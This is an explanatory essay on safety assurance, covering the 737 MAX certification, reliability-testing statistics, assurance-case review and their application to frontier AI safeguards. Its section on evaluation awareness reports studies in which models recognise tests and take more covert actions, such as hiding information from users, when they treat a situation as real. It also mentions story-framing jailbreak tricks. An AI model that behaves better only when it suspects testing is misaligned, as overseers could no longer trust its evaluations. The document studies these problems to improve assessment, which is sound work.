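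### How the aircraft moved away from its safety analysis

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that are rare on passenger flights. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The change made a false activation much more dependent on the pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate it would reach the old limit after

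0.6 / 0.27 ≈ 2 seconds,

but the new one only after

2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9 seconds.

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved a little over one degree. The review team could find no studies to support the FAA guidance behind that assumption. Boeing also had some evidence against it from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in successive versions of a coordination sheet but did not pass it to the FAA, and no specific rule required it to.

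That coordination sheet suggests that scattered paperwork alone didn't cause the crashes. By March 2016, this single Boeing document contained both the new 2.5-degree limit and the ten-second reaction. A careful reader could have seen the problem, but the FAA's engineers didn't have the document.

The documents that the FAA did receive fell behind the design. Boeing had analysed failures of MCAS using revision C of the software requirements, which included only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The review team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the analysis for lower speeds. That reasoning could have been right, but a reader of the safety analysis would not have known to question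 it, because Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the larger role of MCAS.

On the morning Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

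Boeing denies that it hid anything. In its reply to the committee, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name, had called it "new", and had disclosed that it would operate at low speeds. FAA staff had also watched the expanded version during test flights. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff did know of the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020). However, key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general's office that they did not, and Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the change. The FAA as an organisation therefore had information that had not reached the people who needed it for their decisions.

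### Delegation to Boeing

Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a unit within an aircraft manufacturer to approve documents and confirm compliance on its behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and also had to assess the work the FAA kept for itself.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing. It had at first retained approval of both safety analyses that dealt with MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted revision F of the stabiliser analysis and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected revision K of the flight computer analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. The aircraft received its certificate in March.

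Delegation is common in aviation, and the review team did not think that extensive delegation was unsafe in itself. It works if the regulator knows enough to choose which parts to keep for itself. But the documents the FAA used to decide whether to delegate MCAS did not describe the system's sensor inputs or the limits of its power. The review team also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who were doing the FAA's work.

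After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its own certification of MCAS. According to the House committee's account, a draft of that review identified gaps in the information from Boeing but no "noncompliances". The FAA also concluded that an independent reviewer could not have effectively assessed the safety analysis on its own, or understood how MCAS was linked to other systems. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a later audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, likewise found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

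The review team concluded that "extensive and fragmented documentation", together with the lack of a top-down evaluation, made it difficult to assess whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance. This does not mean that the aircraft was noncompliant or that poor documentation caused the crashes.

Better documents would probably not have changed the minds of Boeing's engineers, who had access to everything. In June 2016 they discussed both a faulty sensor and repeated activation of MCAS, and decided that pilots would cope. But better documents might have changed the FAA's view. The review team believed that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded an issue paper, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. The team was judging with hindsight, but the engineers would not have needed a new experiment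 to discover this.

### When scattered evidence is enough

The review team accepted that a manufacturer may split its safety analyses among several documents, provided that these are well organised and clearly record the results for the function as a whole. But it advised the FAA to refuse descriptions of a function that are fragmented in the same way. The evidence can therefore be spread across many documents, as long as a reader can learn in one place what the system does and why it is acceptably safe. For MCAS, a few pages could have explained when it activated, how far it could move the stabiliser, what would happen if its one sensor failed, and why Boeing expected the pilots to recover.

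That top-level argument needs a link from every claim to its evidence, and the link has to name the version. "See the safety analysis" would have sent an FAA engineer to a document about software that Boeing had since replaced. Small error rates in the links also add up. If an argument depends on 20 cross-references and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is only

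0.95^20 ≈ 36 per cent.

All the evidence must also concern the same configuration, meaning the same combination of hardware, software and intended use. Correct version numbers don't guarantee this, because an aircraft's file can accurately cite an analysis of revision C when the aircraft flies with revision E. The owner then has to redo the analysis or explain why it still applies. Boeing's view that high speed was the critical case was such an explanation, and it belonged in the file, where someone could challenge it.

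Evidence against a claim also belongs in the file, next to that claim. Boeing left out a ten-second reaction, so the assessor could not consider it. If Boeing had included it, the company could have argued that the result was untypical because it usually observed four seconds. The assessor might have accepted that or asked for more simulator trials.

When the evidence is spread across many documents, someone has to be accountable for the overall safety argument, with enough authority to stop a change until the argument has been updated to cover it. The chief project engineer on the 737 MAX approved the design of MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. The teams that designed each system also assessed its safety, and the review team could not identify an independent group at Boeing that coordinated their analyses.

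The last condition is a practical test of the others. A competent reviewer who had no part in the work should be able to start from any claim and reach the evidence without help from the people who did it. If the reviewer has to ask someone which test report counts, only that person knows part of the argument, and it will be lost when they change jobs. The FAA's own review suggests that the MCAS documents would have failed this test. The test would also be fair for a frontier AI developer whose argument is spread over a safety framework, a system card and a risk report.

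A file that meets all six conditions can still contain a bad argument, but a reviewer will be able to see that it is bad. Reviewers could not do this with the documents on MCAS.

### Twelve hazards in five documents

To see how these conditions work in practice, suppose that the owner of the boiler house keeps a hazard list, a design report, a test report, an operating manual and a maintenance log. The hazard list contains twelve hazards and describes a safeguard for each. Last spring the owner replaced the burner with a more powerful one. The pressure limit is still 10 bar, but the boiler now makes steam faster.

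An outside reviewer takes each hazard in turn and looks for the evidence.

| | Hazard | Evidence cited in the hazard list | What the reviewer finds | Fully traced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shell bursts at normal pressure | Water test, test report, edition 1 | The shell and the pressure limit are the same | Yes |
| 2 | The relief valve is too small | Flow calculation, design report, edition 2 | The calculation is for the old burner | No |
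| 3 | The relief valve sticks shut | Maker's record, design report, edition 2 | A fitter found the valve stuck in March and noted it in the maintenance log, but the hazard list omits this | No |
| 4 | Someone closes the pipe to the valve | "Operating manual" | No edition or page, and the current manual has no such instruction | No |
| 5 | The shell corrodes | Thickness readings, maintenance log, 4 June | Recent readings, above the minimum | Yes |
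| 6 | The water runs low and the boiler overheats | Cut-off test, test report, edition 1 | The test was with the old burner, which boiled the water away more slowly | No |
| 7 | Unburnt gas explodes when the burner lights | Ignition test, test report, edition 1 | The test was of the old burner | No |
| 8 | Carbon monoxide collects in the room | Alarm test, test report, edition 1 | The alarm is the same and works at the same concentration | Yes |
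| 9 | A hot pipe burns someone | Insulation drawing, design report, edition 2 | The pipes and insulation are the same | Yes |
| 10 | Someone opens a hatch under pressure | None; "staff are trained" | No training record | No |
| 11 | The control panel gives someone a shock | Earthing test, test report, edition 1 | The panel is the same | Yes |
| 12 | An untrained person starts the boiler | None; "only trained staff have keys" | No record of who has keys | No |

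Only five of the 12 hazards (1, 5, 8, 9 and 11), or 42 per cent, are fully traced. Of the other seven, three have evidence about the wrong burner, two have no evidence, one has a broken reference and one has contrary evidence that the list omits.

The owner could describe the same file much more favourably. In a progress report, the owner could write "12 out of 12" because every hazard has a safeguard. A slightly more careful owner could write "10 out of 12" because ten hazards have some document beside them. Both figures would be accurate, but the inspector could not tell from either whether the evidence supports the claims about the boiler running today.

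The count of five has limits. An untraced hazard isn't necessarily dangerous, because the old valve may be large enough for the new burner. The count also gives a burn from a hot pipe the same weight as an explosion, and the burner alone has put the evidence in doubt for three of the hazards most likely to kill someone. An inspector would therefore be wrong to accept the boiler on a score of 11 out of 12 if the missing one was the relief valve. The total also leaves out any hazard that nobody thought to list.

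### The case against a single document

Putting everything in one document would give readers a single place to look and a single signed and dated cover, but the document could still fall out of date. A large document takes a long time to revise, so its authors tend to save up edits while the design keeps changing. If Boeing had merged all its analyses of MCAS into one volume based on revision C, the volume would have been just as out of date when the aircraft flew with revision E.

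Copying a test result into the main document can also leave an error there if the laboratory later corrects the original, and readers may rely on the copy because it is more convenient to read. Linking to the laboratory's own report avoids this, as long as someone checks the link when the report changes.

Putting all the evidence in one document can also obscure important information. Few people will read a document that contains everything, and an assessor can overlook a crucial assumption on page 1,400 as easily as one in a separate file. Making the document short enough to read means someone must choose what to leave out. The FAA's summary of Boeing's hazard assessment was easy to handle but omitted the underlying details. The safety case report for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire in 2006, killing its crew of 14, gave little indication of how many hazards remained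 open.

When the FAA recertified the 737 MAX in November 2020, it decided itself whether the design changes complied instead of delegating those decisions to Boeing. HSToday reports that the FAA also required Boeing to submit a document demonstrating how the changes affected the Speed Trim system and the safe operation of the aircraft. Such a document helps readers navigate the underlying analyses but doesn't replace them.

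The boiler owner could have done the same with a short top-level argument and a list specifying the edition of every document that supports it. When the new burner arrived, the owner could have used the links to find that only hazards 2, 6 and 7 needed reopening. The owner could then have redone one calculation and two tests, issued a new list, and kept the existing evidence on the shell and the alarm unchanged.

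## How much can testing prove?

The rarer a system's failures, the more tests it takes to show that they are rare. The boiler inspector wanted 95 per cent confidence that the relief valve sticks shut no more than once in 10,000 openings. Showing that would have taken about 30,000 openings without a failure, so even 20,000 would have fallen short.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent, so the result of one says nothing about the result of the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester finds the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

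(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 3/n. The inspector would therefore accept 30,000 openings without a failure as showing that the probability is below 1 in 10,000. With one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the maker, who has had one failure in 20,000 openings, would need another 27,000 without a failure.

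The 95 per cent figure means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would pass the test less than one time in 20. The probability that a system that passes has a failure rate of 3/n or less also depends on how likely that was before the test. The two figures agree if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, as in the earlier valve calculations.

### Aircraft and self-driving cars

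Civil aviation has long used a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours for a critical system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that just met this target would still have about a one in ten chance of failing in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems, so the target is not unreasonably strict. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

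Cars have a less demanding target because human drivers set it. In 2013 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse:

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to complete the test. That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

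The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the level of confidence required. With the same limit on deaths, 50 per cent confidence requires 64 million miles of driving, while 99 per cent requires 422 million. Kalra and Paddock say carmakers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components.

A company could cover such distances while carrying paying passengers, but the evidence would then arrive after the decision to let the cars on the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a fatal crash might also force the company to redesign the car, and the earlier miles would then be evidence only about the old design.

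### Why software offers few shortcuts

Two papers from 1993 examined whether software developers could avoid these enormous tests. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed.

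A developer could try to shorten testing by plotting how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults, then projecting the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early. The rest are harder to find, and fixing each one lowers the failure rate less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

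Three teams can also write the same program separately and use the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and far more of the failures coincided than independence would predict. Testing can reveal such overlap in unreliable programs, but Butler and Finelli calculate that in very reliable ones, joint failures could be common enough to invalidate the safety claim and still probably not appear in a century of tests.

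Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what a clean record predicts. For an observer with no other knowledge, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If nothing is known beforehand about a system's reliability, then after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of a billion is about one in a million. A good development process adds only limited assurance. With as little prior knowledge, a process that had succeeded in all ten earlier projects would justify a probability of only 11/12 that the next one succeeds.

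Both papers argue that feasible tests cannot show that a particular program is very reliable, though neither claims that such software is impossible. Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on demonstrating it by experiment, and liked neither. The aviation industry chose to rely on prescribed good practice for software, which is why its guidelines list activities instead of a failure rate. The British nuclear inspectorate tried to avoid needing software with such high reliability. Its draft guidance of 1991 did not let anyone assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate system.

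### Starting from justified belief

The rule of three ignores what the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge in a "prior", which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and is then updated with the test results. But nobody has evidence for every part of a prior, and when the tests produce few or no failures, the parts chosen without evidence can determine the answer.

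Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor specify only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then considers every full prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Zhao and colleagues applied it to the 275 million miles. Suppose that a company designs its cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers and that, before any road test, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that it has succeeded. The assessor wants to be 95 per cent confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. In the least favourable prior, the 90 per cent sits exactly on the design goal and the other 10 per cent sits just above the human death rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to catch. Over 69 million miles, a car at the design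 goal has a 99.2 per cent chance of killing nobody, and the slightly dangerous car has a 47 per cent chance. After a clean record, the assessor's confidence is therefore

(0.9 × 0.992) / (0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.470) ≈ 95 per cent.

Prior belief has cut the required test from 275 million miles to 69 million. An assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence that the system meets the design goal needs 476 million. By the same formula, starting at 50 per cent requires 273 million, almost the same as under the rule of three, and starting at 95 per cent requires no testing. Most of the proof can therefore come from the prior, so a critic should examine the prior as closely as the mileage.

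*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests a way to justify a prior. A self-driving car may have a simple subsystem that brings it to a safe stop without using machine learning. Engineers can verify this subsystem by conventional methods, then check how many similar systems passed the same verification but later turned out to have faults.

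The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independent of the other miles, and that neither the car nor its surroundings change. It can't support a claim that the cars are safer than the design goal, however far they drive, because the assessor has given no reason to believe they are.

### Ten thousand failed attempts to misuse a model

A developer of frontier AI can test its safeguards by having people or programs try to get dangerous help from the model, such as instructions for making a weapon. Suppose that 10,000 attempts all fail. If they are independent and typical of real misuse, the rule of three bounds the success rate at

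3 / 10,000 = 0.03 per cent.

This still allows up to 300 successes in a million attempts, and a widely used model could face that many attempts. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other knowledge should give only a 1 per cent chance that the next million attempts will all fail.

The attempts are also unlikely to be independent. Testers often take one trick, such as asking the model to write a story in which a chemist explains the recipe, and produce many variations of it. Suppose that the 10,000 attempts are really 100 families of 100, and that the correlation between results within a family is 0.5. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of a family and r is the correlation:

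10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 198.

The test is worth about 200 independent attempts, and the bound rises to about 1.5 per cent. A simple case explains why. Suppose that the safeguards either block a trick completely or let half of its variations through. With 100 variations, the testers would almost certainly discover any weak family, so they have in effect tested 100 tricks. By the rule of three, up to 3 per cent of all tricks could still be weak, and half of the attempts that use them would succeed. (Other patterns of clustering with the same correlation can give a lower bound, so 1.5 per cent is a rough figure.)

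| Correlation within a family | Effective number of attempts | Bound on the success rate | Successes allowed in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 30,000 |

Testing more variations of the same tricks barely helps. With 1,000 per family, the developer would run 100,000 attempts but raise the effective number only from 198 to 200. Adding 100 new families of the original size would double the effective number. The developer also can't measure the correlation from this test, because attempts that all fail don't show which ones would have succeeded together. It would have to estimate the correlation from earlier models whose safeguards did fail.

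If an assessor suspects that the results of successive tests are linked, a longer record without failures can be less convincing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case and shows that confidence first rises as the system passes more tests, but eventually falls. Even a good system with a small failure rate should fail sometimes, so after enough passes the better explanation is that the tests are too easy or that the checker misses failures.

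Salako and Zhao found that confidence levels off instead of falling when software is simple enough that it might contain no faults, as with some reactor protection systems. In their formula, an assessor who starts 70 per cent sure that the software is perfect, and 10 per cent sure that its test results are linked, can never get beyond about 87.5 per cent confidence. Nobody could reasonably start out 70 per cent sure that a frontier model has no weaknesses.

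### Attackers, users and new versions

A relief valve is exposed to the same steam whether or not it worked yesterday, but people attacking a model adapt to the results. An attacker who fails can try something else, and one who succeeds can publish the method for thousands of others to copy. Attackers' success rate therefore depends on their skill, their persistence, and what they have already learned, so a tester can't sample it as a fixed property of the model. A developer can at best hire skilled testers, give them time to adapt, and report how much effort they spent, but the result only describes what those testers achieved with that effort.

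Ordinary use can also differ from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results predict a program's reliability in service only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs it will receive, and that the same program can be much less reliable at one site than at another. A test of short conversations in English gives little evidence of how a model will behave when it works for hours with access to a company's files.

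Test results may no longer apply once the model changes. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended the RAND conclusion but noted that it assumes the system and its pattern of use don't change. A developer that retrains its model every few months, or edits the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, breaks this assumption more often than a carmaker does. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired software for a long time.

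Evidence from testing an old version of a system can still have some value for a new version. Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper extends their method to cases where the assessor can justify some confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. For an AI model, that confidence would need its own evidence, since training that improves one behaviour can damage another.

The records must also be detailed enough to distinguish between kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. This software can err by braking needlessly or by failing to brake. They found that counting both errors together can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the records cautiously. A single error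 rate for a filter on an AI model would likewise not distinguish blocking a student's chemistry homework from letting through a recipe for nerve gas.

### When a model recognises the test

Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. More runs on the same test bench would only have added false confidence. An AI model can undermine a test in a similar way without being designed to. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use "evaluation awareness".

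In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell when they are being tested. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a random test and a random real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on tasks in which a model used tools than on plain conversations.

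Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents evidence that it does. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if they treated the situation as a test and more if they treated it as real. So part of the improvement may disappear in real use, and the test results cannot show how much.

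Developers have reported the same problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more in some experiments. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Apollo Research found no flagrant misbehaviour in a preliminary examination, but the model mentioned tests so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment.

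Counting how often a model remarks that it is being tested probably understates how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. Even partial recognition weakens the evidence. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 2,000 are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03 to 0.15 per cent. This calculation is still optimistic, because the tests that the model fails to recognise may be the easy ones.

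### Claims that testing can support

Tests are much better at exposing a weakness than at ruling one out. If a trick works 1 per cent of the time, 300 independent tries have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, which is enough to refute a claim that the trick never works. The developer doesn't need a representative sample to find a weakness this way, and an attacker who adapts makes the search more realistic.

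Tests can also establish moderate claims. American drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars cause injuries no more often. By the same arithmetic, if 3,000 independent and realistic attempts at a particular kind of misuse all failed, that would show with the same confidence that at most one in 1,000 such attempts succeeds.

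A developer can multiply the failure rates of two safeguards only if they fail independently. If a model refuses all but one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses only one dangerous answer in 1,000, multiplying gives one failure in a million. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter, so this repeats the mistake about three versions of a program. The developer should test the filter on attempts that have already got past the model. The test would need 3,000 of them, and if only one attempt in 1,000 gets past the model, collecting them would take 3 million attempts. By the rule of three, testing the pair directly would take the same number. Switching off the model's refusals would produce dangerous answers faster, but then the developer must explain why the requests that get past the refusals are no harder for the filter than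 the rest.

Real use can add evidence that would be too expensive to gather in a laboratory. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on releasing self-driving cars in stages, where each period of safe operation justifies somewhat more driving in the next. The same approach could work for an AI model that a developer first gives to a few hundred vetted users. But crashes are easy to notice, while a user who obtains instructions for making something dangerous has good reason to keep quiet, and the developer's records would then count that conversation as safe.

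## How is a safety argument judged when testing cannot settle it?

When testing cannot provide enough confidence that a system is safe, an argument has to supply the rest. The assessor could cut the self-driving test to 69 million miles only because they were already 90 per cent confident in the design. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains the certification of airliners in the same way. Regulators rely both on tests of an aircraft's software and on prior confidence that it contains few or no critical faults. Someone therefore has to judge whether the reasons for that prior confidence are good.

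Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the safety firm Adelard, and John Rushby have developed one of the most detailed methods for judging a safety argument. It is called *Assurance 2.0*, after their 2020 manifesto. Reviewers check the argument's logic, weigh the evidence, look for reasons to doubt either, and decide whether any remaining doubts could matter.

### Building an argument about the future

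The reviewer who traced the boiler owner's 12 hazards found recent thickness readings for the shell and counted that hazard as fully traced. But readings from June only describe the shell in June. Suppose that the next inspection is four years away. Nobody can test today whether the shell will last until then, so the owner has to argue for it:

- The shell will be strong enough to hold steam at 10 bar for the next four years.
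  - It needs at least 10 mm of steel. *Evidence: a design calculation.*
  - It is now at least 12 mm thick everywhere. *Evidence: ultrasonic readings at 40 points.*
  - It will lose at most 0.2 mm a year to corrosion. *Evidence: yearly readings over the past eight years.*
  - Side-claim: nothing except corrosion will weaken it.

After four years the shell would still have

12 − 4 × 0.2 = 11.2 mm.

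Under Assurance 2.0, every step above the evidence should be deductive where possible, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. The first three claims alone don't guarantee the conclusion, because the steel could also crack from repeated heating and cooling. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a step whose supporting claims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion is either fallacious or missing a claim, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

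The side-claim closes the gap by stating a condition that must hold for the step to work. Logically it is one more supporting claim, but Bloomfield and Rushby list it separately because such conditions are often the main source of doubt. In an argument that deals with hazards one by one, for example, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete. The argument can still be wrong, but a reviewer now knows to look for errors in the evidence and the side-claim. An author can abuse this form by adding a side-claim such as "nothing else can go wrong", which makes any argument deductive but moves all the doubt into that claim.

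A safety argument must establish what its evidence measures, and then what that measurement means for safety. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with bullet holes in American aircraft returning from missions in the Second World War. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines 1.11. The count was accurate, but the statistician Abraham Wald realised that it was not a reason to put more armour on the fuselage. It covered only planes that had survived, and planes hit in the engines were less likely to return, so the engines needed the armour.

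A reviewer can weigh evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that 90 per cent of shells that are thick enough look clean from the outside, but so do 80 per cent of those that are too thin. A clean exterior is then very weak evidence that a shell is thick enough. If an ultrasonic survey gives a good result for 95 per cent of thick shells and 5 per cent of thin ones, a good result multiplies the odds that the shell is thick enough by 19. Repeating the survey with the same gauge would add much less, because the gauge would probably give the same result again even if the first was wrong.

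### Three doubts about the boiler

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of an argument, whether a claim, an item of evidence or a reasoning step. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which give reason to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only give reason to doubt it. The inspector raises three defeaters against the owner's argument.

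The inspector first asks whether the ultrasonic gauge reads too high. The technician had measured a steel block of known thickness before and after the survey, and the gauge was right to within 0.1 mm both times. Even if every reading was 0.1 mm too high, the shell would still be 11.1 mm thick after four years. The owner has refuted this defeater and records both the question and the answer.

The second doubt is that 40 readings could miss a small, deep pit. The owner can't rule this out without scanning the entire shell. A technician scans the band around the waterline, where pits have formed in similar boilers, and finds none. An isolated pit elsewhere would probably cause a leak before the shell burst, and the staff check for leaks every day. The owner changes the claim to "at least 12 mm thick, apart from possible isolated pits" and records such pits as a residual risk, which the inspector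 accepts.

Then the inspector reads the purchasing records. In July, after the last readings, the owner stopped buying the chemical that removes oxygen from the boiler's water. All eight years of corrosion data come from treated water, and similar boilers without treatment have lost 0.6 mm a year. At that rate the shell would have

12 − 4 × 0.6 = 9.6 mm,

which is too thin. This defeater sinks the claim. In Assurance 2.0, a claim that loses its support also takes away the support of every claim above it, however strong the other evidence is. The owner could resume the treatment, or bring the inspection forward to two years, when the shell should still have 10.8 mm. Either way, the owner has to revise the argument and let the inspector challenge it again.

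### When can reviewers stop looking for doubts?

Bloomfield and Rushby require an argument to be "indefeasible", which means that reviewers have considered and countered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that would change the decision. This doesn't require certainty, because doubts that wouldn't change the decision can remain. For example, the boiler may still have pits, but neither the owner nor the inspector thinks that possibility should keep it off.

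Small doubts can add up, so reviewers also have to consider them together. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that checks software for errors, where people must review any case the program can't decide. Ten such cases might be acceptable, but not 100.

Indefeasibility is a standard of proof expressed in words, and like other such standards, it can be applied with more or less rigor. A reviewer who searched for doubts for an afternoon and one who searched for a month could both report that no serious doubt remains. Anyone relying on such a report needs to know who searched, for how long and with what access.

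In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend that a safety argument go through three rounds of criticism, by the team that wrote it, by colleagues who did not work on it, and by outsiders. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other side. This comparison works best when the two sides have similar resources, because a critic with two weeks and limited access is a weak opponent for a company that has worked on its model for a year.

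Critics also need to know which errors to look for. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, examined three industrial safety cases and found that fallacies were frequent and followed common themes. The three compiled a list of fallacies for developers and regulators, and Greenwell, Knight and colleagues published a version in 2006.

An argument is circular if its evidence assumes the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a test that is meant to show that a model lacks an ability but was built on the assumption that AI models lack it. An argument equivocates if a term changes meaning partway through. For example, an argument about a boiler might use "strong enough" to mean "will not burst" in one line and "will not burst even at 15 bar" in another. An owner who says that the boiler is sound because nobody has reported a leak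 is arguing from ignorance, unless someone has been looking for leaks.

Software can catch few of these errors. Bloomfield and Rushby's tool checks that the parts of an argument connect properly, but it doesn't interpret the claims, so a person still has to notice when a word has changed its meaning.

### Putting a number on confidence

Doubt about the argument can matter more than the risk that the argument calculates. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a simple way to combine them. Suppose that the boiler's safety case puts the chance of a burst at 1 in 100,000 per year, and that if the argument is wrong the chance is 1 in 100. With 95 per cent confidence in the argument, the overall risk per year is

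0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 1/2,000.

This is about 50 times the risk calculated in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. Raising the valve's calculated reliability would hardly change the total.

So it would be useful to calculate confidence in the whole argument from confidence in its parts. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is

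0.95^10 ≈ 60 per cent.

If the claims may depend on each other, the only guaranteed minimum comes from adding up the doubts:

1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50 per cent.

The probability that every claim is true is at its minimum when no two claims can be false together, because each claim then adds its full 5 per cent of doubt. If the claims are either all true or all false, the probability is 95 per cent.

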